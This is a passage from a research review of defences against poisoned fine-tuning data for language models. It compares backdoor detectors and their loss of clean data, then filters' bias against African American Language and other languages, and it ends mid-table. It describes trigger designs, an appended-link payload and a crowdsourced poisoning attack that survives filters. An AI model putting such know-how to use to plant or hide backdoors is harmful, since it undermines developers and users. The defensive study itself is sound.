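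Wu and colleagues' GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG compression, to each example's gradient matrix. It keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result and reduces that to 32 numbers. It then splits the examples into two clusters by the angles between these lists of numbers and deletes the smaller cluster. The reasoning is that a backdoor links many different prompts to one response, which the model learns differently from ordinary question answering. Because the method always deletes one of the two clusters, it removes examples even when the whole dataset is clean.

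GradSentry, by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, scores each example separately. It takes the first eighth of the rows and columns of the gradient matrix and computes the 16 largest singular values σ₁, …, σ₁₆, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. It converts them to shares, qⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ, and the score is their entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

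s(x) = −(1 / log 16) · Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ.

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all sixteen are equally strong. If there were only four directions, with shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the score would be 0.42. GradSentry removes examples that score above a threshold, which it normally sets from the distribution of scores.

Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score high because the model must learn two things from them at once, the normal task and the link between trigger and response. A simpler cause, response length, may also contribute. In the gradient formula, each token adds one term with a single direction. If the loss covers only the response, a one-token answer produces a gradient with one direction and a score of essentially zero, while a longer answer's gradient can spread over many directions. In these tests, every poisoned response was a normal answer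 followed by a sentence telling the user to click a link, which made it longer than the normal answer alone.

The experiments don't show how much of the score reflects length. If much of it does, the forty-line proof in a dataset of short chats would be at risk of removal, and the detector would work less well on data where long responses are normal. GraCeFul might also put valid medical answers in a separate cluster if they all end with the same disclaimer, much as the poisoned answers here share a final sentence.

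### Clean losses of CUBE, GraCeFul and GradSentry

Zhao and colleagues ran all three detectors on four question-answering datasets, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B with 10% of the examples poisoned. They report recall and F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but not the false positive rate. It can be worked out from the other two. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of poisoned examples removed, FN the number missed and FP the number of clean examples removed. In a dataset of N examples with a share p of poison, recall r and false positive rate f, these are TP = rpN, FN = (1 − r)pN and FP = f(1 − p)N. Substituting and solving for f gives

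f = [p / (1 − p)] · (2r/F1 − r − 1).

With 10% poison and 100% recall, this simplifies to f = (2/9) · (1/F1 − 1). On the WebQA dataset, with rare tokens as the trigger, GradSentry had a recall of 100% and an F1 of 71.50%:

f = (2/9) · (1/0.7150 − 1) ≈ 0.089.

WebQA had 3,401 training examples, of which 340 were poisoned. GradSentry and CUBE both caught all of the poisoned examples, but they also removed clean ones. GradSentry removed about 9% of the clean examples, or about 271. CUBE's F1 was 52.31%, which implies that it removed about 20%, or about 620.

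Zhao and colleagues also ran the detectors on the same datasets without poison and directly reported how much data survived. The next table gives the percentage of clean examples removed with no poison and with 10% poison. The 10% figures are calculated with the formula and are for the rare-token attack.

| Dataset | CUBE, 10% poison | CUBE, no poison | GraCeFul, 10% poison | GraCeFul, no poison | GradSentry, 10% poison | GradSentry, no poison |
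|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebQA | 20.3 | 20.6 | 0 | 47.5 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| FreebaseQA | 33.8 | 33.8 | 0 | 4.3 | under 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CoQA | 44.2 | 43.2 | 0 | 22.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NQ | 9.2 | 8.8 | 0 | 8.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

CUBE removes nearly the same share of clean data whether or not the dataset has been poisoned. It seems to remove clean questions here because of how they cluster, which the poison hardly affects. The share is not always this stable, though. On NQ, it rose from 9% to 35% when the attack put trigger words in several parts of the prompt, and to 42% when the trigger was a biblical style.

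GraCeFul removed no clean examples from poisoned data in any of the sixteen combinations of dataset and attack, but it deleted nearly half of WebQA when there was no poison. This is because the method always splits the data. A large, uniform block of poison gives it an obvious place to split, but without one it splits the clean data. A developer who filters as a precaution doesn't know whether the data is poisoned, and GraCeFul's scores on poisoned data don't show how much clean data it would remove from an unpoisoned dataset.

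GradSentry removes little clean data in either condition, except on WebQA, where the clean scores are more spread out and overlap with the poison scores. The loss also depends on which layer is used. When Zhao and colleagues computed the same score from some middle layers, recall was still 100%, but F1 fell to 18.18%. The formula then gives f = 1, meaning the filter deleted the whole dataset. Recall of 100% is therefore no evidence of a good filter unless the clean loss is also known.

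The 10% poisoning rate is also high. At that rate, GradSentry deleted 271 clean WebQA examples to remove 340 poisoned ones. If only 1% of the dataset were poisoned and the false positive rate stayed the same, it would delete about 300 clean examples to remove 34.

Accuracy changed much less than the amount of data did. This table averages over the four attacks and compares each filter with training on the unfiltered, poisoned data.

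| Dataset | Clean data removed by CUBE | Accuracy change, in points | Clean data removed by GradSentry | Accuracy change, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebQA | 21% | −3.2 | 8.9% | −0.6 |
| FreebaseQA | 35% | −1.6 | under 0.1% | −0.2 |
| CoQA | 40% | −1.3 | 0.1% | +0.7 |
| NQ | 24% | −1.2 | 0.6% | +0.1 |

CUBE deleted over a third of the clean examples in FreebaseQA, but the model's score fell by less than two points. The test questions resemble the training questions, and the model apparently learned most of what it needed from the remaining examples. These averages cannot show whether the model got worse at a particular kind of question.

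Small differences in the table may also be noise. In one FreebaseQA run, GraCeFul removed every poisoned example and no clean ones, so the loss of clean data can't explain why the resulting model scored 54.55%, compared with 62.25% without filtering.

The training method also matters. In Wu and colleagues' own WebQA test with rare tokens, CUBE removed about 22% of the clean data, a similar share to what it removed for Zhao and colleagues, but accuracy fell by 9.1 points. Both teams trained small add-on matrices instead of the whole model, but Wu and colleagues also updated the output layer. Fine-tuning on clean WebQA data raised their model's accuracy from 29.33% to 46.41%, so the drop with CUBE erased more than half of that gain.

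### Word frequency

The simplest detectors don't need a model at all. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested one that compares word counts in the suspect dataset with those in a reference dataset. For each word w, it computes

ratio(w) = (count of w in the suspect data) / max(1, count of w in the reference data),

and it flags examples on the basis of these ratios. The lower limit of 1 avoids division by zero for words that the reference data lacks.

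A trigger word that appears in 40 poisoned examples and nowhere in the reference has a ratio of 40. A common Yoruba word that appears 40 times has the same ratio if the reference is all in English. A word that occurs only once has a ratio of at most 1. This filter therefore tends to keep isolated oddities, which a loss filter might delete, and to flag small groups of examples that share a vocabulary. The shared vocabulary could be dialect spellings, trade jargon or the keywords of an obscure programming language. Draganov and colleagues found that their filter flagged formatting marks around blocks of code.

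The choice of reference therefore largely determines whose clean data is at risk of removal. Draganov and colleagues used Alpaca, a public set of English instructions, as the reference for their basic filter, and set the threshold to flag 5% of another public dataset, Dolly. The filter flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset of short answers that they had generated themselves.

### Language-model judges

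A judge is a language model prompted to assess whether each example's prompt and response look suspicious. Its score is usually a yes or no or a rating on a scale, and the wording of its instructions takes the place of a formula. Draganov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-mini 1,000 examples and had it list suspicious themes, then used it to remove every example that matched one of them. This basic judge flagged 7.8% of the clean dataset, more than twice as much as the word counter. In a dataset the size of Alpaca (52,000 examples), the judge would remove about 4,100 clean examples and the word counter about 1,900. The attack introduced in the paper survived both filters.

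The two-step procedure can remove valid examples that share a theme with suspicious ones. For instance, if the sample contained a few odd religious texts, "religion" might be added to the list, and ordinary questions about prayer could then be removed too. A judge can also flag rare but correct material as an error, particularly in languages or fields where it performs poorly. But some of its false positives may be worth removing. In a second test, on a dataset with a planted trigger word, the judge flagged 6.0% of the examples without the trigger, and Draganov and colleagues explain that these also had objectionable content.

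The judge flagged fewer clean examples when Draganov and colleagues gave it a full description of the attack. In two other poisoned datasets, it flagged at most 0.07% of the clean examples and caught all of the poison. Real defenders rarely have such a description, so the 7.8% is a more realistic guide to how much clean data a precautionary filter would remove.

### A test on crowdsourced mathematics data

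The attacks in the question-answering tests all ended with the same suspicious sentence, but *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested filters against poison that looks like normal training data. A contributor submits examples in which the prompt asks for a question on some mathematical topic and the response is a sensible question. No individual example contains an error, a strange word or anything harmful. A model trained on these examples becomes more likely to reveal questions that other contributors submitted.

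Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from OpenMathInstruct, a public dataset of math problems and solutions, and tried three general-purpose detectors of unusual text. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text and scores an example by its distance from them. DATE trains a model on artificial tasks, such as spotting replaced words, and looks for texts on which the model does badly. SIK converts text embeddings into sparse features and measures how isolated each example is. They ran each detector on the prompts alone, the responses alone and the two together, which made nine settings. After removing duplicates, they flagged the 2% of examples with the highest scores. The tenth setting was a language-model judge, which rated the complete examples for relevance, safety and privacy, among other things.

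The best result came from applying CVDD to the responses, with a precision of 0.369, a recall of 0.388 and an F1 of 0.378. The filter caught about 38 poisoned examples, missed more than 60% of them, and deleted about 65 clean ones. The responses were probably the most revealing part because in the poisoned examples they were questions, while nearly all the others were solutions.

Five of the ten settings caught no poisoned examples and removed only clean ones, around 100 each when they scored full pairs or responses. On responses, SIK did only as well as deleting 2% of the data at random, which would have caught about two poisoned examples. DATE had the highest recall, 0.400, when it scored only prompts, but its precision was 0.020. Many of the poisoned prompts were probably identical, and the numbers are consistent with DATE finding two of only five distinct poisoned prompts left after deduplication.

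The clean losses in these nine settings are small only because Furukawa and Oprea fixed the share of data to be flagged at 2%. To catch most of the poison with the same scores, a developer would have to flag far more. The judge, which had no such limit, caught about 4% of the poison with a precision of 0.017, or roughly 230 clean examples deleted for four poisoned ones. Those clean examples are about 4.6% of the clean data, so the judge was slightly more likely to flag a clean example than a poisoned one.

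## Filters that removed dialects and languages other than English

Most research on whether filters remove some people's language more than others' concerns pretraining data. The studies below cover filters that remove text for being toxic, low-quality or not in English, and none measured how a poison filter treats different dialects. Their results are still relevant because some of these filters score text in the same ways as poison filters, by matching particular words, measuring a language model's loss or using a language-model judge's ratings. A general outlier detector also showed a gap between groups on the tweets in Shekhar and colleagues' study. But several of the pretraining filters never estimate what is typical of a dataset, so they can remove a group's text for reasons other than the group being small.

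### The C4 word blocklist

C4 is a collection of English web pages that Google built to pretrain its T5 language model. One filter deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, which included "porn", "sex" and several slurs. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without this filter.

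To estimate dialect, Dodge and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, using each tweet's location and census data on race and ethnicity. The model gives a document a probability for each of the four varieties of English in the table, and they assigned each document to the most probable variety.

| Most probable variety | Documents removed by the blocklist |
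|---|---:|
| AAL | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Filtering kept documents in White-aligned English at a rate about 36 percentage points higher than documents in African American Language (AAL). In the filtered collection, 97.8% of documents were in White-aligned English and 0.07% were in AAL.

The blocklist also removed much text that was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and the largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the documents. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a sample that Dodge and colleagues read, 22% of the deleted documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

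A blocklist flags a word regardless of who is using it. The list includes a slur that Black speakers also use among themselves without giving offence, so a page of friendly conversation can be removed for containing it. A blocklist would probably remove a smaller share of demonstrations than of web pages, because a long web page is much more likely to contain a listed word than a short prompt is.

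### How much of the removed text was AAL

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the count with the same dialect model and got figures close to the earlier ones. They found 447,032 documents in African American Language (AAL) in the version of C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 in the version with it, a loss of 37%. The whole collection shrank by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million.

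However, the dialect model was itself unreliable on web pages. Deas and colleagues had three AAL speakers with a background in linguistics read documents that the model had labelled AAL. The readers found features of AAL in 44.7% of the documents to which the model gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The readers thought that about half of the texts with features of AAL were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be written by a human.

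The 42% is therefore not the share of AAL writing that C4 lost. Real AAL writing might contain fewer of the listed words than rap lyrics do, so the true loss could be smaller. But Deas and colleagues also found signs of some loss when they ran a program that recognises 17 grammatical features of AAL, such as the habitual "be". Every feature was less frequent after the filtering. The most common feature before filtering, leaving out "is" or "are" (as in "he running"), was much less prominent afterwards. The blocklist apparently changed both how much of the dialect a model would see and which parts of it.

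As intended, the blocklist removed many texts that the readers considered unsuitable for a language model to produce. But the readers also judged 28.9% of the remaining AAL texts inappropriate, including some whose writers had disguised a listed word with asterisks. The readers often disagreed with one another about what was appropriate.

### A quality classifier modelled on GPT-3's

Developers later turned from word lists to classifiers that learn what good text looks like. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish reference texts from ordinary web pages and used it to filter the web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier from its published description. It is a logistic regression, which computes

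P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − w · c(x))),

where c(x) records the words and short phrases in document x, w holds a weight for each of them and b is a constant. The reference texts were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. The ordinary pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 newspapers at US high schools and linked the schools to census data. Articles from richer, more urban and better educated areas scored higher on average. Each factor had a modest effect when they held the others constant. A one-point rise in the average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, went with any one of the following:

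- 14 percentage points more of the population living in urban areas;
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree;
- a doubling of home values;
- a quadrupling of the number of students.

Suppose one school is in an entirely rural county where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $125,000, and another is in an entirely urban county where the figures are 60% and $500,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 11 points between their average scores. The factors in the regression together account for only 14% of the variation among schools, so the classifier was mostly responding to other things.

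Subject and style also affected the classifier's scores. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, other things being equal, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. Conversations between a user and an assistant are often short and full of these pronouns, so a classifier like this one would be particularly bad for filtering demonstrations.

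The score also correlated weakly with other measures of quality. It did not differ between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. On 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign learners, its correlation with the examiners' marks was only 0.12, and the essay question predicted the score much better than the marks did. A developer who filtered with it would lose text from poorer and more rural places without getting noticeably more accurate text.

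The school data describe places rather than writers, and contain no measure of dialect. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) uses more direct information about writers, the descriptions they give of themselves on their own websites, to document what English pretraining filters do. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) cites this work as evidence that language filters, which are meant to keep English and remove everything else, can exclude people who speak non-standard varieties of English.

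### Sixteen filters compared on AAL

Deas and colleagues tested 16 more recent filters on AAL and on White Mainstream English (WME), the variety associated with white Americans and usual in, for example, Wikipedia. From a large web collection called RedPajama-v2, they took documents that the dialect model rated at least 80% likely to be AAL and an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be WME. Because the filters use different scales, they converted each score to

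z = (score − mean) / standard deviation,

with the sign chosen so that a higher value always meant that the filter was more likely to keep the document. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL documents a lower average score.

| Kind of filter | What earns a high score | Higher average score |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | Resembling English | WME |
| Toxicity classifiers | Not resembling comments that people labelled toxic | WME |
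| Two classifiers with Wikipedia as their only reference | Resembling Wikipedia | AAL |
| Other quality filters, including language-model raters | Resembling other reference texts, being predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia, or a good rating for quality or educational value | WME, with one exception |

Two of the three exceptions rely on Wikipedia, which is odd because Wikipedia contains very little AAL. One possible explanation is that many of the "AAL" documents were about musicians, as the readers had found in C4, and Wikipedia has many articles about musicians. The filters may therefore have favored these documents because of their subject rather than their dialect.

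The same problem affects the main result. In C4, fewer than a third of the documents in this range of probabilities had any recognisable feature of AAL. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, much of the AAL sample consists of pages such as lists of search terms, which a quality filter should remove. The AAL documents were also shorter, averaging 510 words or word pieces compared with 785 for WME, and some quality filters favour long documents. Deas and colleagues compared average scores rather than removal rates, so the experiment does not show how much AAL any of these filters would remove at a given threshold.

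A second experiment used texts of known origin: transcripts of conversations with AAL speakers, tweets, and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the transcripts a higher average score than the other two sources, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. A filter can evidently score the same dialect quite differently depending on the kind of text. The experiment had no matching WME texts, so it did not measure a gap between dialects. The transcripts' higher scores are only partly reassuring for post-training, because people probably type to a chatbot more as they write on social media than as they speak in a recorded interview.

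The dialect model labels about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a web collection, as AAL. The share falls to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the subset that a classifier rated as educational. A document labelled AAL was therefore roughly thirty times less likely than an average document to survive that selection. Some of this gap must reflect the removal of junk and song lyrics, which few people would call educational. But a model trained only on FineWeb-Edu would still have almost no everyday AAL to learn from.

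### Filters compared by the people mentioned

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied whose names disappear when filters remove text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl and found about 128,000 mentions per sample of people listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They grouped these people by gender and by origin, where "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions lost.

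| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Word list from HateBase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
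| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Overall, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, though the difference was negligible with Perspective. The C4 list removed about 4% of mentions of women and 2.2% of mentions of men. The two quality classifiers removed mentions of men at a higher rate. OpenWebText is the collection of pages recommended on Reddit that Gururangan and colleagues also used as a reference.

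Some of the removals were intended. Among Western women, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed "pornographic actor" more often than any other occupation, although it was not among the most common occupations before filtering. Other removals look like mistakes. The phrase "married to", for example, was one of the five most frequent matches for the HateBase list. It does not suggest hatred, and it may well occur more often in sentences about women.

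The quality classifiers worked poorly as toxicity filters, removing less harmful text than deleting the same number of sentences at random would have. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that the other five filters had flagged as harmful. The one based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.

These results concern the people mentioned in a text, not the people who wrote it. A newspaper profile of a female Nigerian novelist counts as a mention of a post-colonial woman even if a man in London wrote it in standard English. The results therefore provide no evidence that a filter removes a dialect. They do show that the group that loses most can change completely from one kind of filter to another. A developer who replaced a word list with a quality classifier would reverse the gap between men and women and delete many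 times more text.

### Reward models as filters for post-training data

Developers who filter post-training data are more likely to use a reward model than a list of bad words, since reward models score responses to prompts. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL). They started with 1,843 prompts from a standard test set, RewardBench, each with a better and a worse response. A program then translated all the prompts and responses into AAL, using grammar and spelling rules that AAL speakers had checked. A reward model is correct on a pair if it gives the better response the higher score.

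All 17 models did worse on the African American Language (AAL) versions. Average accuracy was about 78% on the originals and 4 points lower on AAL. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 points and was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly scored a refusal above an answer when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the answer "1234" above the refusal when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

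Mire and colleagues did not use these scores to filter data, but a developer could delete every preference pair in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. This would be a natural defence against swapped labels like those that Sanderson and colleagues planted. With the average accuracies above, the filter would delete about 22% of the correctly labelled pairs in WME and about 26% of those in AAL. Both dialects would lose a lot of clean data, and the 4-point gap between them is small compared with the gap for the C4 blocklist. But the pairs deleted only in AAL could include ones like the PIN example, which teach a model to be safe with people who write in AAL.

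A developer could also remove demonstrations whose responses a reward model scores below a threshold, but the evidence on whether this would disproportionately remove AAL is mixed. All 17 reward models gave the rewritten AAL responses a lower average score than the WME originals, with moderate to large effect sizes. Mire and colleagues then tested the models on 2,365 pairs of real AAL texts, mostly tweets, and human translations into WME. Six models scored the WME version significantly higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

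The rewritten texts may have scored badly partly because they were unnatural. In an earlier evaluation, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the output of the spelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model could reasonably mark down strange spelling in any dialect. The real texts are limited evidence too, because they came without prompts and look little like a chatbot's answers. They also did not come in pairs of better and worse responses, so the 4-point drop in accuracy was measured only on rewritten text. It seems likely that filtering with some reward models would remove AAL demonstrations at a higher rate, but developers would have to test their particular model on real examples.

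The scores were more consistent when the prompt was in AAL and the replies differed only in dialect. All 17 models scored the WME reply higher than the AAL reply, at least with rewritten text. Many developers produce demonstrations by generating several responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. With these reward models, that procedure would tend to pair AAL prompts with WME responses. Some users may prefer this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that wrote in AAL as less trustworthy than one that wrote in standard English. Losing AAL prompts is probably worse than losing AAL responses, because a model can understand AAL without writing it, and it learns from the prompts to understand people who write in AAL.

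### Instructions in other languages

Languages other than English often make up a very small part of post-training data. *M-DaQ* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.01% of the examples in the instruction data for Meta's Llama 3 were multilingual. A filter that deleted the 5% of such a dataset with the highest outlier scores could in principle delete every multilingual example.

*M-DaQ* is about selecting good instruction data in 18 languages. Zhao, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work, but no measurements of their own, to argue that general-purpose language-model judges are unreliable for this because their standards vary between languages. Their description of the data does suggest how a scorer that learned mainly from English could go wrong. The data came from a translation of the English Alpaca instructions, and the weaker responses typically had factual errors carried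 over from English, awkward phrasing from machine translation, or content that did not suit the country where people speak the language.

Suppose a Greek user asks which number to call in an emergency. A translated American answer might give 911, while an answer written in Greece would give 112. A scorer trained mostly on American text may rate 911 as more plausible and give the correct answer the worse score. The same could happen with school systems, tax rules or table manners. Because the translated answer closely follows the English original, it is likely to resemble the scorer's training text more than an answer a native speaker wrote from scratch.

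However, removing a lot of multilingual data is not necessarily harmful. Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained a scorer on pairs of original and expert-revised responses in all 18 languages, then selected examples for quality and variety. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the selection and another on the full set. In six languages, human experts judged the answers of the model trained on the selection at least as good in 78% to 85% of comparisons on average, depending on the test. According to an automatic judge, the gains were especially large for languages with little data, such as Tagalog and Malay. Strict filtering can benefit speakers of a language when much of its data is bad translation, provided that the scorer rates the quality of text in that language accurately.

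Even a simple language-identification filter can remove text that mixes languages. It estimates the probability that a text is in a given language and removes the text if that probability is too low. A question that begins in Spanish and ends in English, as many bilingual people write, may fail the test for both languages. So may a correct solution in which the model reasons partly in Chinese before answering in English. A developer may want to remove such solutions because most readers cannot follow them. But a filter for poisoned data could remove the same examples because attackers have used changes of language as triggers, and bilingual users would then lose harmless demonstrations.

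### An English quality classifier adapted to other languages

Recent evidence also suggests that a score derived from an English classifier can work fairly well in other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) started with the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, which rates how educational an English web page is. They translated about 5 million web pages from 100 languages into English, rated the translations, and trained a small network to predict these ratings from a numerical representation of the original page. The network can then rate a page in any language that the representation covers.

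Researchers used a classifier to keep the top 10% of pages in each language, then pretrained models of several sizes on those pages. On INCLUDE, a test with questions about particular regions, these models did slightly better than models trained on the same amount of text without this selection. They should have done worse if the classifier had removed local knowledge.

| Model size | Without quality classifier | With adapted classifier |
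|---|---:|---:|
| 1 billion parameters | 28.2% | 29.1% |
| 3 billion parameters | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | 38.0% | 38.2% |

On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, the largest model scored 61.6%, compared with 61.4% for a model whose data came from a classifier built with examples from many languages. A version of the adapted classifier trained only on English pages led to a lower score, 59.3%. Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that the adaptation does not itself introduce regional or cultural bias, as long as the English classifier and the numerical representation are unbiased. That is a substantial condition, given how little AAL is left in FineWeb-Edu.

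The result is encouraging for quality filters but applies only partly to poison filtering. Sabolčec and colleagues tested the models' knowledge, but they did not examine whose writing the classifier removed or compare dialects within a language. They also had far more web text than they needed, so they could replace the deleted pages with good ones and train every model on the same number of words. A developer who deletes rare demonstrations from a post-training set usually has no spare data to replace them.

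The selection method also protected small languages because it compared each page only with others in the same language. Even in languages it had not seen in training, the classifier scored encyclopedia-style articles above ordinary web pages, but all the scores were lower than in familiar languages. A single threshold for the whole dataset, as in a typical outlier filter, could therefore remove a good article in an unfamiliar language while keeping a mediocre one in English.

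## What a model loses when hard demonstrations and rare skills are removed

A demonstration can be an outlier just because it is hard. Most of the evidence on the value of such examples comes from filters that select post-training data for difficulty or quality, in datasets without an attacker. A poison filter would remove a different set of examples, so these results apply to it only as far as the two sets overlap.

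### Why hard demonstrations resemble errors and poison

Hard solutions can have a high loss, as wrong ones do, but a single unexpected step may not raise the average loss much. If a 500-token solution has a loss of 0.5 on each ordinary token and 8 on each of the ten tokens in its key step, its average loss is only 0.65. A solution that uses unfamiliar methods or notation throughout has a much higher average loss.

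Solutions to hard problems also tend to be long. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer a solution in OpenMath, a public mathematics dataset, the less often a strong model solved the same problem in 32 attempts. *MMFineReason* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.8 million worked solutions to questions about images, and those for puzzles and games averaged 4,810 tokens, compared with 1,262 for general questions. If a detector's gradient score rises with length, as GradSentry's may, it could flag solutions to hard problems just because they are long.

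Still, there is some reason to distrust hard examples. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new mathematics problems with answers, then checked the answers with a stronger model. The less often their own model solved a problem, the more likely the problem was to be invalid, so a filter that measures only difficulty cannot separate hard but valid problems from invalid ones.

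### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a model may need to learn from single examples that look like outliers. The argument concerns classifiers and has four steps:

1. Each class consists of many subtypes, such as different species of bird photographed in different settings. When the frequencies of the subtypes have a long tail, a dataset of n examples contains many subtypes that appear exactly once.
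2. A model often cannot classify a subtype correctly until it has seen at least one example of it.
3. If a subtype makes up about 1/n of all data, learning its single example improves the model's answers on about 1/n of future cases. If the subtype is far rarer than that, learning the example gains almost nothing.
4. A single example does not reveal how common its subtype is. To get the gains from the useful single examples, the model has to fit the useless ones too.

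Suppose a developer collects 1,000 demonstrations, and a model can answer a subtype of question only if it has trained on at least one demonstration of that subtype. Common subtypes account for 85% of questions, and the table describes the rest. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of subtype | Number of subtypes | Share of questions, each | Expected to appear exactly once | Accuracy gained from those |
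|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncommon | 100 | 0.1% | 37 | 3.7 points |
| Extremely rare | 5,000 | 0.001% | 50 | 0.05 points |

The dataset contains about 87 demonstrations that are each the only one of their subtype, and more than half of them are nearly useless. But a filter that deleted all 87 would lower the model's accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. Deleting 87 demonstrations of common subtypes would not lower it, as long as at least one of each subtype remained.

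Feldman's theorem generalises this. If U is the number of single examples that the trained model gets wrong, then

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · E[U],

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a subtype. The chance that a subtype appears exactly once is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subtypes that do. In the example it is about 0.00043, and 87 × 0.00043 gives the same loss of almost 4 points.

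Feldman also calculates the added error for a standard long-tailed distribution, in which the i-th most common of 50,000 subtypes has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their subtype. With ten equally common classes, a model that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

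The theorem concerns what a learner fits, but it applies to filters through Feldman's definition of memorisation. The degree to which a model memorises the label of example i is

Pr[correct on i after training on S] − Pr[correct on i after training on S without i].

This difference is large when a subtype has only one example and the model cannot work it out from other data. If a filter deletes that example, the model is left with only the second probability, however good the training method is.

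The argument weakens when many rare examples are wrong. Feldman shows that the harm from not fitting an example is proportional to how much likelier its given label is to be correct than any other label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, notes that memorising many errors can make a model worse, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. If a large share of the unusual examples were poisoned, deleting all the unusual examples could be worth the loss.

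Unlike Feldman's classifiers, language models also start with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining. A model that has read thousands of pages about tides may not need a demonstration of how to read a tide table. The argument probably applies best to skills that pretraining did not teach, or to conventions found only in the developer's data. However, a memorised example may be useful beyond its own subtype. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model combine their features in new cases.

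The first strong experimental support for the theory came from image classifiers. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated how much individual training images affected a network's accuracy on individual test images. The networks had memorised outliers and mislabelled images, but also images that significantly improved their accuracy on similar-looking test images. Systematic tests of the theory on language tasks began with *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022).

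An example's memorisation score does not show whether the example is useful. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023), a review, points out that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones both score high. Only the useful ones help the model on at least one test example. A developer can therefore recognise a useful demonstration of a rare skill only if the tests include that skill.

### How the value of hard demonstrations depends on dataset size

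To study difficulty in fine-tuning, Liu, Chen and colleagues divided three datasets into thirds by solution length and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on each third. The table gives the model's accuracy after fine-tuning, in percent. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training data | Test | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
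|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
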